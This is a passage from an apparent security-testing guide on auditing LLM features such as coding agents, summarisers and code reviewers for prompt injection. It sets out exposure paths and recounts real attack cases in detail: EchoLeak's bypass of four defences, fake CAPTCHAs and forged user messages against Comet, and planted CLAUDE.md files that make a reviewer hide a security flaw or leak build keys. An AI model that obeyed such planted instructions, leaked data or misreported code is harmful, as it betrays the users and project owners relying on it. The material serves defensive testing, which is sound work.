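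Auditors can easily miss some of an application's traffic. Chaser Systems' *What data do coding agents send, and where to?* intercepted traffic from seven coding agents between July and September 2025. Some components ignored the editor's proxy settings, so the firm captured all traffic at the network level instead. Junie, an assistant for JetBrains editors, sent the paths of recently viewed files, the contents of the current file and all changes from the session. It also sent text to GPT-4o mini for summarising, although the tester had selected Claude Sonnet 4. Helper models like this belong on the map, because a planted instruction might influence them before the main model reads anything.

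An assistant may also send text without being asked a question. In an exercise from NBIS's *Copilot and VSCode* (2026), the code-completion tool sends a file's contents as soon as the user types one character in it. If an assistant runs on a company's servers, the tester has to record traffic between those servers and the model, because the browser's traffic shows only what the developer sent and what came back.

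Logs cover weeks of ordinary use, so they can reveal inputs that a short recording misses, such as the error message of a tool that rarely fails. But they may be incomplete, because an application can log its prompt before a software library adds the tool definitions. Comparing the three sources can help explain differences between them. Text that appears in the traffic but not in the company's code probably comes from a library or a supplier. An input that appears only in the code may be switched off or rare.

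### Listing the data and credentials within reach

The tester lists everything the feature's credentials can open, including data that the feature never needs and that no product description would mention. For example, Chaser Systems asked the coding agents to read a file of cloud passwords outside the project folder. Codex CLI read it without asking for confirmation, Claude Code usually read it after one confirmation, and Gemini CLI refused.

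Tools that run commands extend the model's reach furthest. *Authority Is Not a String* divides the effects of a coding agent's tools into reading, writing and executing. An unrestricted command can read secrets, use the network and rewrite a project's history with all the user's privileges. If an assistant can run such commands, the tester should list everything the user's account can open on that machine and every network connection it can make.

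The assistant's records of its own work are another store of private data. In its notes on the April releases of its coding assistant, GitHub (2026) mentions debug logs that persist across sessions and an experimental feature that keeps past chats in a searchable local database. A chat about a confidential customer could remain in that database long after the developer has closed the original document.

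The software company's assistant can read three private stores: the internal documents, the private repository and the build credentials. It does not need the credentials, and can read them only because it runs on the build system, which supplies them to every program there.

### Listing the ways out, and the harms that need none

Data can leave the application through anything an outsider can observe. The familiar routes are web requests, images, links, emails and public posts. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) adds DNS lookups, which can carry data in the requested domain name and get past many controls that block web requests. Data can also leave in files if the assistant can save them where outsiders can read them.

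A tool may do more than its description suggests. The description of VS Code's Simple Browser tool said it was for testing local websites, but GitHub's assessment found that it also opened external ones. Text planted in an issue led the agent to read an access token from a local file and open an outside address with the token in it, without confirmation from the user. The tool now asks before it opens a new address. Testers should try each tool with an outside address, whatever its description says.

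Writing a file can also have an immediate effect. In the same assessment, the editor saved each change to disk before prompting the user to keep or undo it. When the agent edited a settings file, the editor reloaded the file and ran a command from it before the user could respond.

Auditors need to check each entry in a list of approved addresses. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* describes EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot that pointed an image at an approved Microsoft address. The service at that address generated link previews, so Microsoft's server passed the request on to the attacker. cirosec reads the source code and configuration of the program that formats the model's answers in a chat window, because some of these programs can display buttons and forms as well as images and links.

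*Silent Egress* (2026) shows that an agent can send data out through a tool call while its visible answer reveals nothing, so the answer is poor evidence that no data leaked. The paper instead uses observed network traffic to identify leaks. A tester can do the same by recording every outgoing connection from the test system while the assistant performs ordinary tasks.

Some attacks do harm without sending data out of the system. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* assigns these a "null channel" and gives the destruction of data as one example. False answers also belong in this category, so the tester lists each decision that people base on the model's output. The software company relies on two kinds of output, the summary of a document or an issue and the verdict on a proposed code change.

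### Joining the lists into exposure paths

A leak path combines one item from each part of the lethal trifecta: an outside input, a private store and a way out. Outsiders can write to five of the assistant's six inputs, all except the chat, where only developers can write. There are three stores and three ways out (public comments, web requests and image links), which gives 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 candidate leak paths. Each of the five inputs could also distort either of the two decisions, which adds 5 × 2 = 10 paths.

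In one leak path, a stranger plants an instruction in an issue, a developer asks the assistant to summarize new issues, and the assistant copies the build credentials into a public comment. Writing out each step is useful because it shows what the user has to do for the attack to work.

The same arithmetic can be used to estimate the effect of a design change. The company could block outside images and remove the web-fetching tool, but keep public comments because the assistant has to answer issues. It could then move the assistant off the build system, which would put the credentials out of reach. *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026), by the French security agency ANSSI and its German counterpart, also recommends limiting such systems' access rights.

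| Design | Leak paths | Decision paths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As built | 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 | 5 × 2 = 10 | 55 |
| Without web requests and image links | 5 × 3 × 1 = 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Also without build credentials | 5 × 2 × 1 = 10 | 10 | 20 |

Neither change affects the decision paths, so their share of the total rises from less than a fifth to half. A company that thinks only about leaks could make both changes and still have an assistant that approves malicious code.

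The table leaves out unwanted actions. For example, a planted instruction could make the assistant post a public comment recommending a malicious download, without needing any private data. Each such action would add as many as five more paths, one for each input that outsiders can write.

### Choosing which paths to test first

The tester can rule out some paths with little effort by asking the assistant in chat, without any injection, to read a canary from one of the stores and send it through one of the ways out. If the network blocks image links from every store, the tester can remove 15 paths from the list. If only the model refuses, those paths stay on the list, because another wording might succeed.

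Microsoft advises teams to set priorities by impact and to let likelihood shape the response. It warns that multiplying the two can make a severe risk look negligible, although something that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day in a very large product. A short audit still has to choose between paths of similar impact, and there it makes sense to start with those that are easiest for an attacker. For the assistant as built, the first five tests might be these:

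| Order | Path | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Issue text → build credentials → public comment | Anyone can file an issue, and a thief could use the keys to publish malicious software under the company's name |
| 2 | File on an unmerged branch → review verdict | Anyone can propose a change, and a false approval could put dangerous code into the product |
| 3 | Uploaded PDF → internal documents → image link | A developer has to upload the file, but the browser then loads the image without a click |
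| 4 | Tool description → private repository → web request | The attacker has to be the supplier or break into its systems, but the text can reach the model in every session |
| 5 | Tool result → summary | A false summary may mislead a developer, who can often check it against the original |

These five tests use every outside input, store, way out and decision at least once, so a broken assumption anywhere on the map may show up early. The tester can then work through the remaining paths in a provisional order of impact, but can rate severity only after the tests show what an attacker can achieve.

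The number of paths does not measure how likely an attack is. If the tester listed the results of two tools separately, the assistant would have 54 leak paths instead of 45, with no change in the risk. Cutting the paths from 45 to 15 does not necessarily reduce the risk by two-thirds either, since most attackers might have used public comments anyway.

Cui (2026), in *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, scanned 67 repositories of real agent software and found 23,866 potentially sensitive operations, such as running a command or opening a network connection. The scan found evidence that an input might influence 41 percent of them. Cui separately reproduced 22 behaviours from a pilot group. One was a confirmed vulnerability, another was awaiting disclosure, and safeguards protected the other 20 under the conditions tested. The pilot group is too small and too separate from the main scan to give a general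 rate, but its results are a good reason not to report candidate paths as vulnerabilities.

The map can go out of date quickly. Paixão and colleagues found that one release of Claude Code replaced 18 tool definitions with a single search tool, and the next release restored them a day later. Trail of Bits' *Continuous TRAIL* (2025) leaves the client's team to decide which parts of the threat model to maintain after the engagement. For an LLM feature, the lists of inputs, stores and ways out are probably most worth maintaining, and the team should update them whenever it adds a tool or changes a permission.

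## Testing features that summarise documents

After mapping the exposure paths, testers can try the ones that begin in a document. Summarising a document is less safe than it looks, because text written by the document's author often makes up most of the prompt. Users who ask for a summary have usually not read the original, so a false summary is hard to notice.

### From the file to the model

The user uploads or opens a document, or the application retrieves one from a mailbox, shared drive or document store. The user may not know that a retrieved document exists. A text extractor then turns the file into plain text. If the text is long, the application may cut it into passages and send only some of them to the model, which writes the summary.

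Most text that a person doesn't see enters the model's input when the application extracts text from the document. A Word file records the colour and size of every letter, but an extractor may discard both. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* explains that Microsoft's writing assistant strips the formatting before it reads a document, so white text on a white background reaches the model like any other text. NetSPI, which sells penetration tests, lists comments, metadata, image descriptions and email footers as other hiding places in *Understanding Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-Integrated Workflows*.

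| Where the text is | Why a person misses it | When it reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| White or tiny text in the body | It blends into the page | The extractor ignores colour and size |
| Comments in a PDF or Word file | The reader has hidden the comments | The extractor includes them |
| Metadata, such as the title and keywords | Most programs show it only in a properties window | The application adds it to the prompt |
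| Alt text (a written description of an image) | Browsers normally show the image instead | The extractor keeps it |
| Faint text in an image or scan | It looks like part of the background | The application runs text recognition, or the model reads images directly |
| The footer of a long email | Few people read that far | The application does not cut the email short |

A tester can find out which rows apply without attempting an attack. They put a different nonsense word in each hiding place, submit the file and search the logged prompt for the words. They repeat this for each file type, because PDF and Word files often go through different extractors. Without access to the logs, the tester can ask the assistant to list unusual words in the document, but a missing word proves little, since the model may have received it and left it out. The same limitation applies to images sent directly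 to the model, because the log contains no text from them.

Willison describes an attack by Ayush Paul on Anthropic's Claude chat application, in which a website sent hostile text only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude. A tester who opened the same address in a browser would have found nothing wrong. Testers therefore need to save the text that the application received rather than rely on a screenshot of the page.

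NetSPI recommends removing comments, metadata and hidden fields before a model reads a document. This is worth doing, but an attacker may not need to hide anything if no person will read the document.

The choice of model also affects the result. In *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025) built an agent that could fetch web pages and search a company's internal documents. They asked it to summarise a blog post containing instructions, in white text on a white background, to look up a confidential project code and send it to an outside server. They also tried rewording the instructions, translating them into Hindi and encoding them. The agent leaked the code in 72.4 percent of trials with Grok 4, 14.8 percent with Llama 4 Scout and 6.0 percent with Claude 3 Haiku. Newer models have replaced all three, and the study ran each variant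 only once per model. Still, a twelvefold difference between models on the same task is a good reason to repeat these tests whenever the firm changes its model.

### Leaks, unwanted actions and false summaries

An instruction planted in a document can make the model leak data, trigger an action or spoil the summary, and each harm leaves different evidence. To detect a leak, the tester looks for a canary (a unique string placed in the data beforehand) outside the application, for example in the log of a server standing in for the attacker's.

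To detect unwanted actions, the tester compares the account before and after the summary, including sent mail, the calendar, saved files and the assistant's memory. Changes to memory are easy to overlook because their effects may appear much later. Microsoft describes "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages that open an assistant with a ready-made prompt containing a hidden instruction to remember a particular company as the best supplier. In Microsoft's example, a chief financial officer clicks such a button and gets a biased recommendation weeks later. Microsoft has seen numerous real attempts to plant instructions this way.

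Scheduled summaries deserve particular attention because they may run with nobody watching. *When Your AI Assistant Follows the Wrong Instructions* (Heil, 2026) introduces skill poisoning, an attack on the saved instructions that an assistant loads for a type of task. The hypothetical victim is an executive who has Microsoft's Copilot Cowork summarise ten newsletters from a private Gmail account every morning, without the IT department's knowledge. An auditor who asks only about approved uses would miss this use.

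An attacker can make an application produce a false summary without making it leak data or take an action. According to iTnews, the Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy found that instructions in an outsider's email could make Outlook's Copilot change meeting times in a daily summary. Måløy also used a forged tool result to make Copilot report that the organisation was under cyberattack. A tester can detect such changes only by comparing the summary with the source.

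### The Comet audit

Trail of Bits mapped Perplexity's Comet browser to prepare for attacks on its assistant. The testers worked in April 2025, before the browser launched, and published their account in February 2026. They wanted to find out whether a web page could steal private information from a user who had only asked the assistant to summarise the page. They chose Gmail as the target because an assistant inside a browser can open any site where the user is signed in.

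They used four techniques, often in combination:

- **Summarisation instructions.** The page contained directions for summarising it. The agent often followed them, probably because they looked like help with the user's task.
- **Fake security mechanisms.** The page presented a CAPTCHA or a "validator" that the agent supposedly had to satisfy before it could continue.
- **Fake system instructions.** The testers laid out text on the page to look like a message from the operator.
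- **Fake user requests.** They did the same with a message that appeared to come from the user.

Trail of Bits describes five exploits, all of which sent the user's emails to the attacker's server. Several relied on a redirect. In one, the page contained instructions for the agent to collect pieces of an article from several addresses and combine them. One address redirected to Gmail, so the agent collected the user's emails as if they were part of the article, then sent everything to an address on the attacker's site. A check on the addresses in the instructions would have found only the attacker's site. Testers should therefore include redirects in their test pages and record both the addresses the agent was given and those it reached.

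Other exploits relied more on deception. The fake CAPTCHA came with assurances about privacy and the threat of a 24-hour lockout. The fake validator took the emails and returned "safe". In the two-stage version, a forged user message included an apology for choosing the wrong page, directed the agent to another one and gave it permission to share personal information there. The second page then used that permission to ask for the emails.

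Willison reports that Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that models rely more on the style of a text than on the label that marks who wrote it. This may help explain why forged messages work. If the finding holds, an attacker could still imitate the style even when an application removes counterfeit labels from documents.

One of Trail of Bits' exploits included a warning that the agent would be shut down for poor performance. The first draft contained three accidental typos. When the testers corrected them, the agent recognised the warning as fraudulent and did not act on it. When they restored the typos, the exploit worked. Trail of Bits found this surprising and offers no explanation. The result doesn't establish that typos help attackers in general, but it does show that a trivial change can reverse an outcome. A tester who had started with the corrected version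 might have dismissed the attack. Failed attacks are therefore worth retrying with small changes to spelling and layout, and testers should keep the exact text of every attempt, including any mistakes.

The account gives no success rates, so buyers can't judge how often these attacks would have worked. It does show that they could work, which was enough for Perplexity to close the gaps before launch.

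### One harm, sixty emails

In *Spikee*, Capitella works through a test that a small team could repeat. Spikee is a free tool from the security firm WithSecure, which built a demonstration webmail application to try it on. The application joins the user's emails into one block of text, sends it to a model, asks for a short summary, and displays the result.

1. **Choose one harm.** The attacker wants to steal a password reset code by making the summary include an image whose address contains the code. Capitella prefers one specific harm to thousands of generic payloads, which would be slow and expensive to run.
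2. **Plant the secret.** The test mailbox holds a routine meeting reminder and a password reset message with an invented code.
3. **Build the attack emails.** The tool takes an ordinary email about a colleague's holiday and adds the malicious instruction, wrapped in one of 30 known wordings meant to make a model obey. Each wording appears once on a line of its own and once in brackets, which gives 30 × 2 = 60 emails.
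4. **Send them through the application.** The emails go to the same address that the "summarise" button uses, at a rate agreed with the client. If there is any doubt about the rate, Capitella advises sending one at a time.
5. **Look for the canary.** The tool searches each response for the string that a successful attack would produce.

Nineteen of the 60 emails succeeded, an attack success rate of 31.67 percent. An instruction on its own line worked in 12 of 30 emails (40 percent), and one in brackets worked in 7 of 30 (23.3 percent). One type of wording worked in both of its emails, while the "Do Anything Now" type failed in all six. Each type was tested in so few emails that its success rate has a wide confidence interval and is a poor guide to which wording is best.

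The result proves that a stranger's email can make this application put another email's secret into an image link. A real attack could succeed more often than the test's rate of about one in three, because an attacker who had run the same test would send one of the 19 emails that worked. Capitella suggests using the rate as a benchmark. A developer can rerun the same emails after adding a defence and see whether the rate drops.

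Finding the string in the application's response does not prove that the data leaks, because the browser still has to load the image. A tester can confirm that step by opening the summary in a real browser and checking that the request arrived at the attacker's server with the correct code in it.

A fixed list leaves a lot untested. Every instruction in this run was in English, came at the end of the same holiday email, and targeted the same reset code. Most importantly, Spikee did not revise failed attacks based on how the application responded. Capitella warns that a low attack success rate does not make an application secure, because adaptive attacks have succeeded nearly 100 percent of the time against leading models under some conditions.

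More recent evidence points the other way but isn't strong enough to rely on. Willison reports that in 2026 Fernando Irarrázaval publicly challenged people to extract a secret from an assistant by emailing it. About 6,000 attempts failed. The assistant ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and had explicit rules against acting on the content of emails. Thousands of attempts by people inventing their own attacks are better evidence than trying a list of attacks once. Even so, Willison would not deploy a system in which a successful injection could cause irreversible damage.

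### EchoLeak, where nobody opened the document

In the Comet and webmail tests, the user asked for a summary of the material that contained the attack. EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot mentioned earlier, worked without such a request. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at Aim Labs stole data by sending an employee one email. The employee did not have to open the email, only to ask Copilot an ordinary question later, which caused it to retrieve the email along with internal documents.

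The attack got past four defences:

| Defence | How the email got past it |
|---|---|
| A classifier that blocks prompt injections | The instructions addressed the human recipient and never mentioned AI |
| A filter that removes outside links from answers | The link used a less common format, which the filter did not recognise |
| A browser rule that limits where images load from | The image came from an approved Microsoft Teams address, which fetched the attacker's address itself |
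| References to the sources of an answer | The email told its "recipient" never to refer to it, for compliance reasons |

The researchers kept refining the attack after it first worked, and so found a much more serious flaw than a tester who stopped there would have reported. An early version needed the user to click a link. Using an image instead removed the click, but the first approved address they found, on SharePoint, worked only if the user had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. The Teams address worked without an invitation.

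Copilot also had to retrieve the email. The researchers made it long, divided it into sections with headings such as staff onboarding and leave of absence, and repeated the instructions in each. Copilot then retrieved it in response to questions on various topics. Testers of a feature that searches documents should therefore measure retrieval separately. Suppose the planted email is retrieved for 30 of 100 realistic questions, and the attack works in 6 of those 30 cases. The overall rate is 6 percent, but the model failed in 20 percent of the cases where the email was retrieved. An email written to match more questions might raise the overall rate without any change to the model.

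Ravia calls the central fault an "LLM scope violation", meaning that an outsider's text directs the model to data outside that text. A tester can check for this fault even when every known way of sending data out is blocked. If a stranger's email can make the model select the most sensitive item from the company's own files, a single overlooked link format could be enough to leak it.

Aim Labs contacted Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finalised a patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft registered the flaw as CVE-2025-32711, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and told customers they didn't need to do anything (TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* quotes Microsoft's description). It also confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers.

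Administrators now have a setting that narrows this route, although Ravia believed that no setting could have prevented the attack. *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (Asböck, 2026) describes a preview feature that stops Copilot from basing its answers on external or untrusted emails. It is off by default, so an auditor should ask whether the firm has turned it on. A firm probably can't use it if its staff mainly want summaries of customers' emails, because those emails are external.

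### Instructions that copy themselves

An instruction planted in a document can be copied into a summary or draft, and from there into later ones that use it as a source. *Context Collapse, Part 3* (Måløy, En Klype Salt, 28 July 2026) demonstrates this in Copilot for Word. In its example, an employee downloads a market analysis from a compromised website and uses it as source material for a financial report. Hidden instructions in the analysis make Copilot alter the report's figures and copy the instructions into the report. When a colleague later uses the report as a source, the same thing happens to the new document, even if the original analysis is gone.

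In the demonstration, Copilot halved the financial figures. The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers* adds that the instructions were in white eight-point text and presented the copying as a rule for tracking sources. The attack spreads only when somebody drafts or edits with Copilot while an infected file is among the sources. The user doesn't have to attach that file, because Copilot can find it while searching their OneDrive.

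Microsoft confirmed the behaviour in March and tried twice to stop it. A new editing feature in April blocked the attack's original wording, but Måløy succeeded with a different task on the day he verified the fix. On 14 July, Microsoft moved Copilot for Word to a newer model, GPT-5.5. The next day, Måløy reproduced the attack on the even newer GPT-5.6. The attack still worked when he published after 144 days of coordination, so he withheld the exact wording.

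Microsoft says it uses several layers of defence to block malicious instructions at different points, according to The Next Web. It advises customers to be careful with unknown content and to review what Copilot produces. Måløy gives similar advice. Review is a weak control here because the copied instructions are invisible on the page, and a halved figure looks as plausible as the right one unless the reader checks the source.

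To test whether planted instructions are copied from one document to the next, the tester uses the application to draft document B from a poisoned document A, then starts a new session and drafts document C from B alone. The tester strips the formatting from B and C and searches both for the planted text. The copying rate and the amount of reuse determine whether the instructions keep spreading. If the instructions survive in half of all drafts, and staff use each report as a source for three others, every infected report produces 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 new ones on average, and the number of infected files grows. If staff reuse each report only once, the average is 0.5 and the spread dies out. The tester runs this test in an isolated document store and deletes the store afterwards.

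### The checks to complete

For every file type, and for uploaded and retrieved documents separately, the tester should:

- save the original file, the extracted text and the full prompt, and note any text that only the model received
- plant instructions at the beginning, middle and end of a long document, in case the application drops part of it
- try visible text as well as each hiding place that reaches the model, in more than one language
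- ask only for a summary, then continue the conversation with ordinary follow-up questions
- open the result in the real interface and record every request that the browser and the server make
- compare mail, calendar, files and memory before and after
- use the summary as the source for another document, in a new session
- revise the attacks that fail and try again

The follow-up questions matter because an instruction may take effect only later in a conversation. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* covers a chain of flaws in Microsoft's Copilot (CVE-2026-24299, since patched) that included delayed tool calls and lasting changes to memory.

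### Testing for omissions and slant

Testers can't use a canary to detect an attack that makes a summary leave something out. They need to know in advance what a good summary would contain and how often the feature produces one without an attack, because models also leave things out by mistake.

Suppose the software company's developers use their assistant to summarise a supplier's security report before they adopt a component. The tester writes a report containing ten facts that the developers would need, one of which is an unpatched flaw. There are three versions: the report alone, the report with a hidden instruction to leave out the flaw, and the report with a harmless hidden passage of the same length. The harmless version shows whether extra text alone pushes facts out of the summary. The assistant summarises each version 20 times, and people who don't know which version they are marking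 check each summary against the list of facts. The results might look like this:

| Version | Summaries that mention the flaw | Other facts included, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Report alone | 19 of 20 | 8.1 of 9 |
| With a harmless passage | 18 of 20 | 8.0 of 9 |
| With the planted instruction | 5 of 20 | 8.0 of 9 |

The main finding is the drop from 18 to 5, which an overall completeness score would barely show. The average summary contains 8.0 of the other nine facts in both cases, plus 0.9 of the targeted fact with the harmless passage and 0.25 with the planted instruction, so the score falls only from 89 to 82.5 percent. The tester should therefore count separately how often each fact that an attacker would want to remove appears. Dates, totals and names are easier to check because a short program can compare them with the correct values.

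A summary can include every fact and still mislead, for instance by putting the flaw in the last line after three sentences of praise. To detect this, the tester can give readers the summaries and ask them to make the decision the summaries are meant to inform, such as whether to adopt a component. If far more readers approve the component after reading summaries of the doctored document than after reading summaries of the original, the slant matters in practice. For a feature that compares suppliers, the tester can write two equally good proposals and plant an instruction in one. Repeating the test with the instruction in the other proposal, and with the order reversed, shows whether the preference follows the instruction or just a name or position.

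A misleading summary is a security finding when planted text makes it misrepresent the document. The clearest case is an instruction in one document that changes how the assistant reports another, because whoever wrote the first document should have no influence over the summary of the second. If a supplier writes in plain view that its product has no known flaws, a summary that attributes this claim to the supplier is accurate and is not a finding, even if the claim is a lie.

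Testers with hundreds of summaries to mark may want a second model to do it. That model should receive the list of facts and the summary, but not the doctored document. A model has to read hostile text to judge it, and by then the text may already have influenced the judgement, which is also Måløy's explanation of why the Word attack is hard to stop. An instruction copied into the summary could still reach the marking model, so a person should check a sample of its marks, including some summaries that it passed.

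## Testing features that read code repositories

Like a document summariser, a coding agent reads text written by strangers, but it can usually also run programs, and it often holds a credential for the project it is reading. Some files in a repository also change how the agent behaves. Testers therefore have more to check than whether the model follows instructions planted in the text it reads.

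A repository is a folder of code and related files, with a history of every change to them. Most projects record that history with a program called Git and keep a shared copy on a site such as GitHub or GitLab. On a public project, anyone with an account can usually file an issue, such as a bug report. An outsider can propose a change by editing a personal copy of the repository, called a fork, and opening a pull request, which asks the project's maintainers to merge the edits.

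An automated build is a series of steps that the site runs on a temporary machine in response to an event in the repository, such as a new pull request. A workflow file lists the steps and the events that start them. Builds traditionally compile and test code, but many now start an agent that reviews pull requests or sorts issues, often with nobody watching. A search of GitHub in September 2026 returned roughly 30,300 workflow files that refer to Anthropic's agent for this work, 2,200 that refer to OpenAI's and 1,600 that refer to Google's, according to *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026).

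### Three routes to the agent

| Route | What the attacker supplies | What goes wrong | Does the model take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | An issue, a comment, a pull-request description or code | The agent reads it as material for its task, and the model follows an instruction in it | Yes |
| Instruction file | A file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md | The agent loads it as guidance from the project's owner | Yes, but the text reaches it as guidance to follow |
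| Settings | An ordinary settings file that names a program | The agent, or a tool that it starts, runs the program | No |

Testers should report a separate result for each route, because a product can do well on one and fail on another, and because different people may have to fix each failure. A model's supplier can train it to ignore a suspicious request in an issue, but only the agent's developers can stop the agent from running a program named in a settings file.

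### Pull-request text compared with instruction files

Isbarov and colleagues tested the text and instruction-file routes on live GitHub workflows, using agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. They ran each of eleven attacks five times. Each run used a new repository and a real pull request or issue, because simulations leave out details of the build machine that can determine whether an attack works. The attacker was an outsider who could open pull requests and write comments, but could not change the project's main branch or see its secrets.

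The agents started automatically, without a maintainer's approval. A project can require approval for each outside contribution, and withholding it stops all of these attacks. But a contribution that isn't approved gets no automatic review, and a maintainer who approves one is exposed to the attacks again.

The table shows how many attacks worked on each model. It leaves out an attack that only runs up costs.

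| Model | Through pull-request or issue text | Through an instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

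Six of the nine models resisted every attack that arrived as text, but four of those six followed both instruction files. Only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted attacks by both routes. A firm that tested GPT-5 only with hostile pull-request descriptions would have concluded that its reviewer was safe.

The cause is in the program around the model. Before a review, the build copies the proposed version of the project onto its machine, including any CLAUDE.md that the outsider has added. The agent looks for the owner's guidance in a file of that name, so it loads the outsider's file, and the model cannot detect who wrote it. Anthropic's review agent also directs the model to "always read and follow" that file.

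The researchers wrote an instruction to find and reveal the secret key that the build uses to pay for Gemini. The instruction failed in all five runs on each of the three Gemini models when it was in the pull-request description, but succeeded in all five when it was in an instruction file.

Isbarov and colleagues calculate that, with samples this small, five successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 57 percent, and five failures with a rate as high as 43 percent. They also tested whether the results depended on exact wording by having another model write ten paraphrases of each of two attacks. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, every paraphrase worked in an instruction file and failed in a pull-request description, so the results probably don't depend on exact wording, at least for that model.

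GitHub normally withholds a project's secrets from builds that an outsider's fork starts, but for the Gemini tests the researchers switched Google's published workflow to a setting that supplies them. Google documents this setting with a security warning. Theft of the Gemini key is therefore a risk only for projects that use this setting. An attacker can still steal GitHub's own temporary token or distort a review without this setting, because the agent already has permission to read the project and post comments.

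All three big suppliers have released newer models since, but these may still be vulnerable to attacks through instruction files. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini in the study, followed the instructions in both files.

Claude Opus 4.7 resisted both routes, but an attacker could still run up the project owner's bill without paying anything. A pull-request description of the maximum length that asked for a very long response cost the owner $1.11 each time. Even a refusal cost $0.32, because the model had to read the description first. A hundred such pull requests would cost the owner between $32 and $111.

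### How a planted file hid a security flaw

The attack on the reviewer's judgement needs no stolen credential and leaves very little evidence. Isbarov and colleagues opened a pull request that added a module to protect a website's forms against forged requests. The module compared a secret token from the visitor with the correct one. The comparison took slightly longer when more of the visitor's token was correct, so an attacker could measure response times to work out the correct token piece by piece. A comment in the code falsely described the comparison as safe against this timing attack.

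The same pull request added a CLAUDE.md file with a section headed "Scope Restrictions". This section contained an instruction for reviewers not to flag comparisons in security modules, on the grounds that a separate security team reviewed them. Many companies divide reviews this way, so the instruction looks ordinary. In its review, Claude described the token comparison as appropriate and raised only points unrelated to security.

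As a control, the researchers ran the same pull request without the CLAUDE.md file, and Claude reported the flaw. The misleading code comment was present in both cases, so the file caused the different result. An auditor should run the control as many times as the attack.

A program can't easily detect success here, because the evidence is a sentence missing from a review. The researchers had a model grade each review against a written standard, then checked every reported verdict themselves.

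Suppose a tester tries this on the software company's assistant, which reviews code that outsiders propose. The tester puts a known flaw in a change and runs 20 reviews with the instruction in each of three places. The results might look like this:

| Where the instruction is | Reviews that report the flaw |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 19 of 20 |
| In the pull-request description | 18 of 20 |
| In an instruction file on the outsider's branch | 2 of 20 |

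The company would learn that its model handles hostile descriptions fairly well, but that the assistant must not load instruction files that nobody has accepted. If the middle figure had also fallen to 2, changing how the assistant loads files would not be enough. If the first figure had been only 8, the company would have a poor reviewer with or without an attack.

### GitLab and Hugging Face

Isbarov and colleagues repeated two of the attacks with Claude Code on GitLab and on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. One attack distorted a review and the other stole an access token. Both succeeded in all five runs on both sites when delivered through an instruction file, as they had on GitHub.

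Attacks placed in pull-request descriptions failed every time on GitHub and GitLab. On Hugging Face, the token theft succeeded in all five runs, and the attack on the review succeeded in one. The researchers suspect that the Hugging Face agent gives a description the same authority as an instruction file, but they did not inspect the agent to confirm this.

The researchers wrote the GitLab and Hugging Face workflows themselves, so the results do not test either company's own review product. The results do show that a firm can't assume that a good result on one site will hold on another, even with the same agent and attack.

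### GitLost, and what the agent was allowed to read

An agent that follows instructions in a stranger's issue can do more damage when its credential also gives it access to other repositories. Isbarov and colleagues saw a small case of this with Cline's agent, which started whenever anyone mentioned it in a comment. An issue that looked like a routine diagnostic request led the agent to list the owner's private repositories in its public reply.

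GitLost, which the security firm Noma Security disclosed in July 2026, exposed the contents of a private repository. It targeted GitHub Agentic Workflows, a new feature that lets a project's owner describe a task in plain language and have an agent carry it out. An attacker posted an issue in a public repository and hid instructions in it. The agent read the issue, opened the private repository and published its contents in a public comment.

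InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) reports that the vulnerable workflow started when someone assigned an issue to a person. Outsiders can file issues on GitHub but normally can't assign them, so the attacker had to wait for a maintainer or an automatic rule to do it. Assigning an issue seems routine, so a maintainer has no reason to think that it sends a stranger's text to an agent.

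The leak also required the other two parts of the lethal trifecta. The agent had permission to read a private repository while working on a public one, and to post where the attacker could see. mcp.directory's *GitLost* adds that an MCP server leaked the data, so an auditor should check the credentials behind the agent's tools as well as the permissions in the workflow file.

Reports disagree about who was at fault. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) calls it a critical vulnerability in GitHub's feature, and SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* also treats it as a product defect. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) blames a misconfigured workflow.

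Both descriptions are partly right. The feature let a stranger's issue steer an agent that had access to private code, which is a weakness in the product. But the customer decides which repositories an agent needs to read, and few tasks on a public issue need a private one. An auditor can report the finding without settling the dispute, but should state which permission made the leak possible and whether the firm chose it or accepted it as a default, since a default will apply again to the next workflow someone creates.

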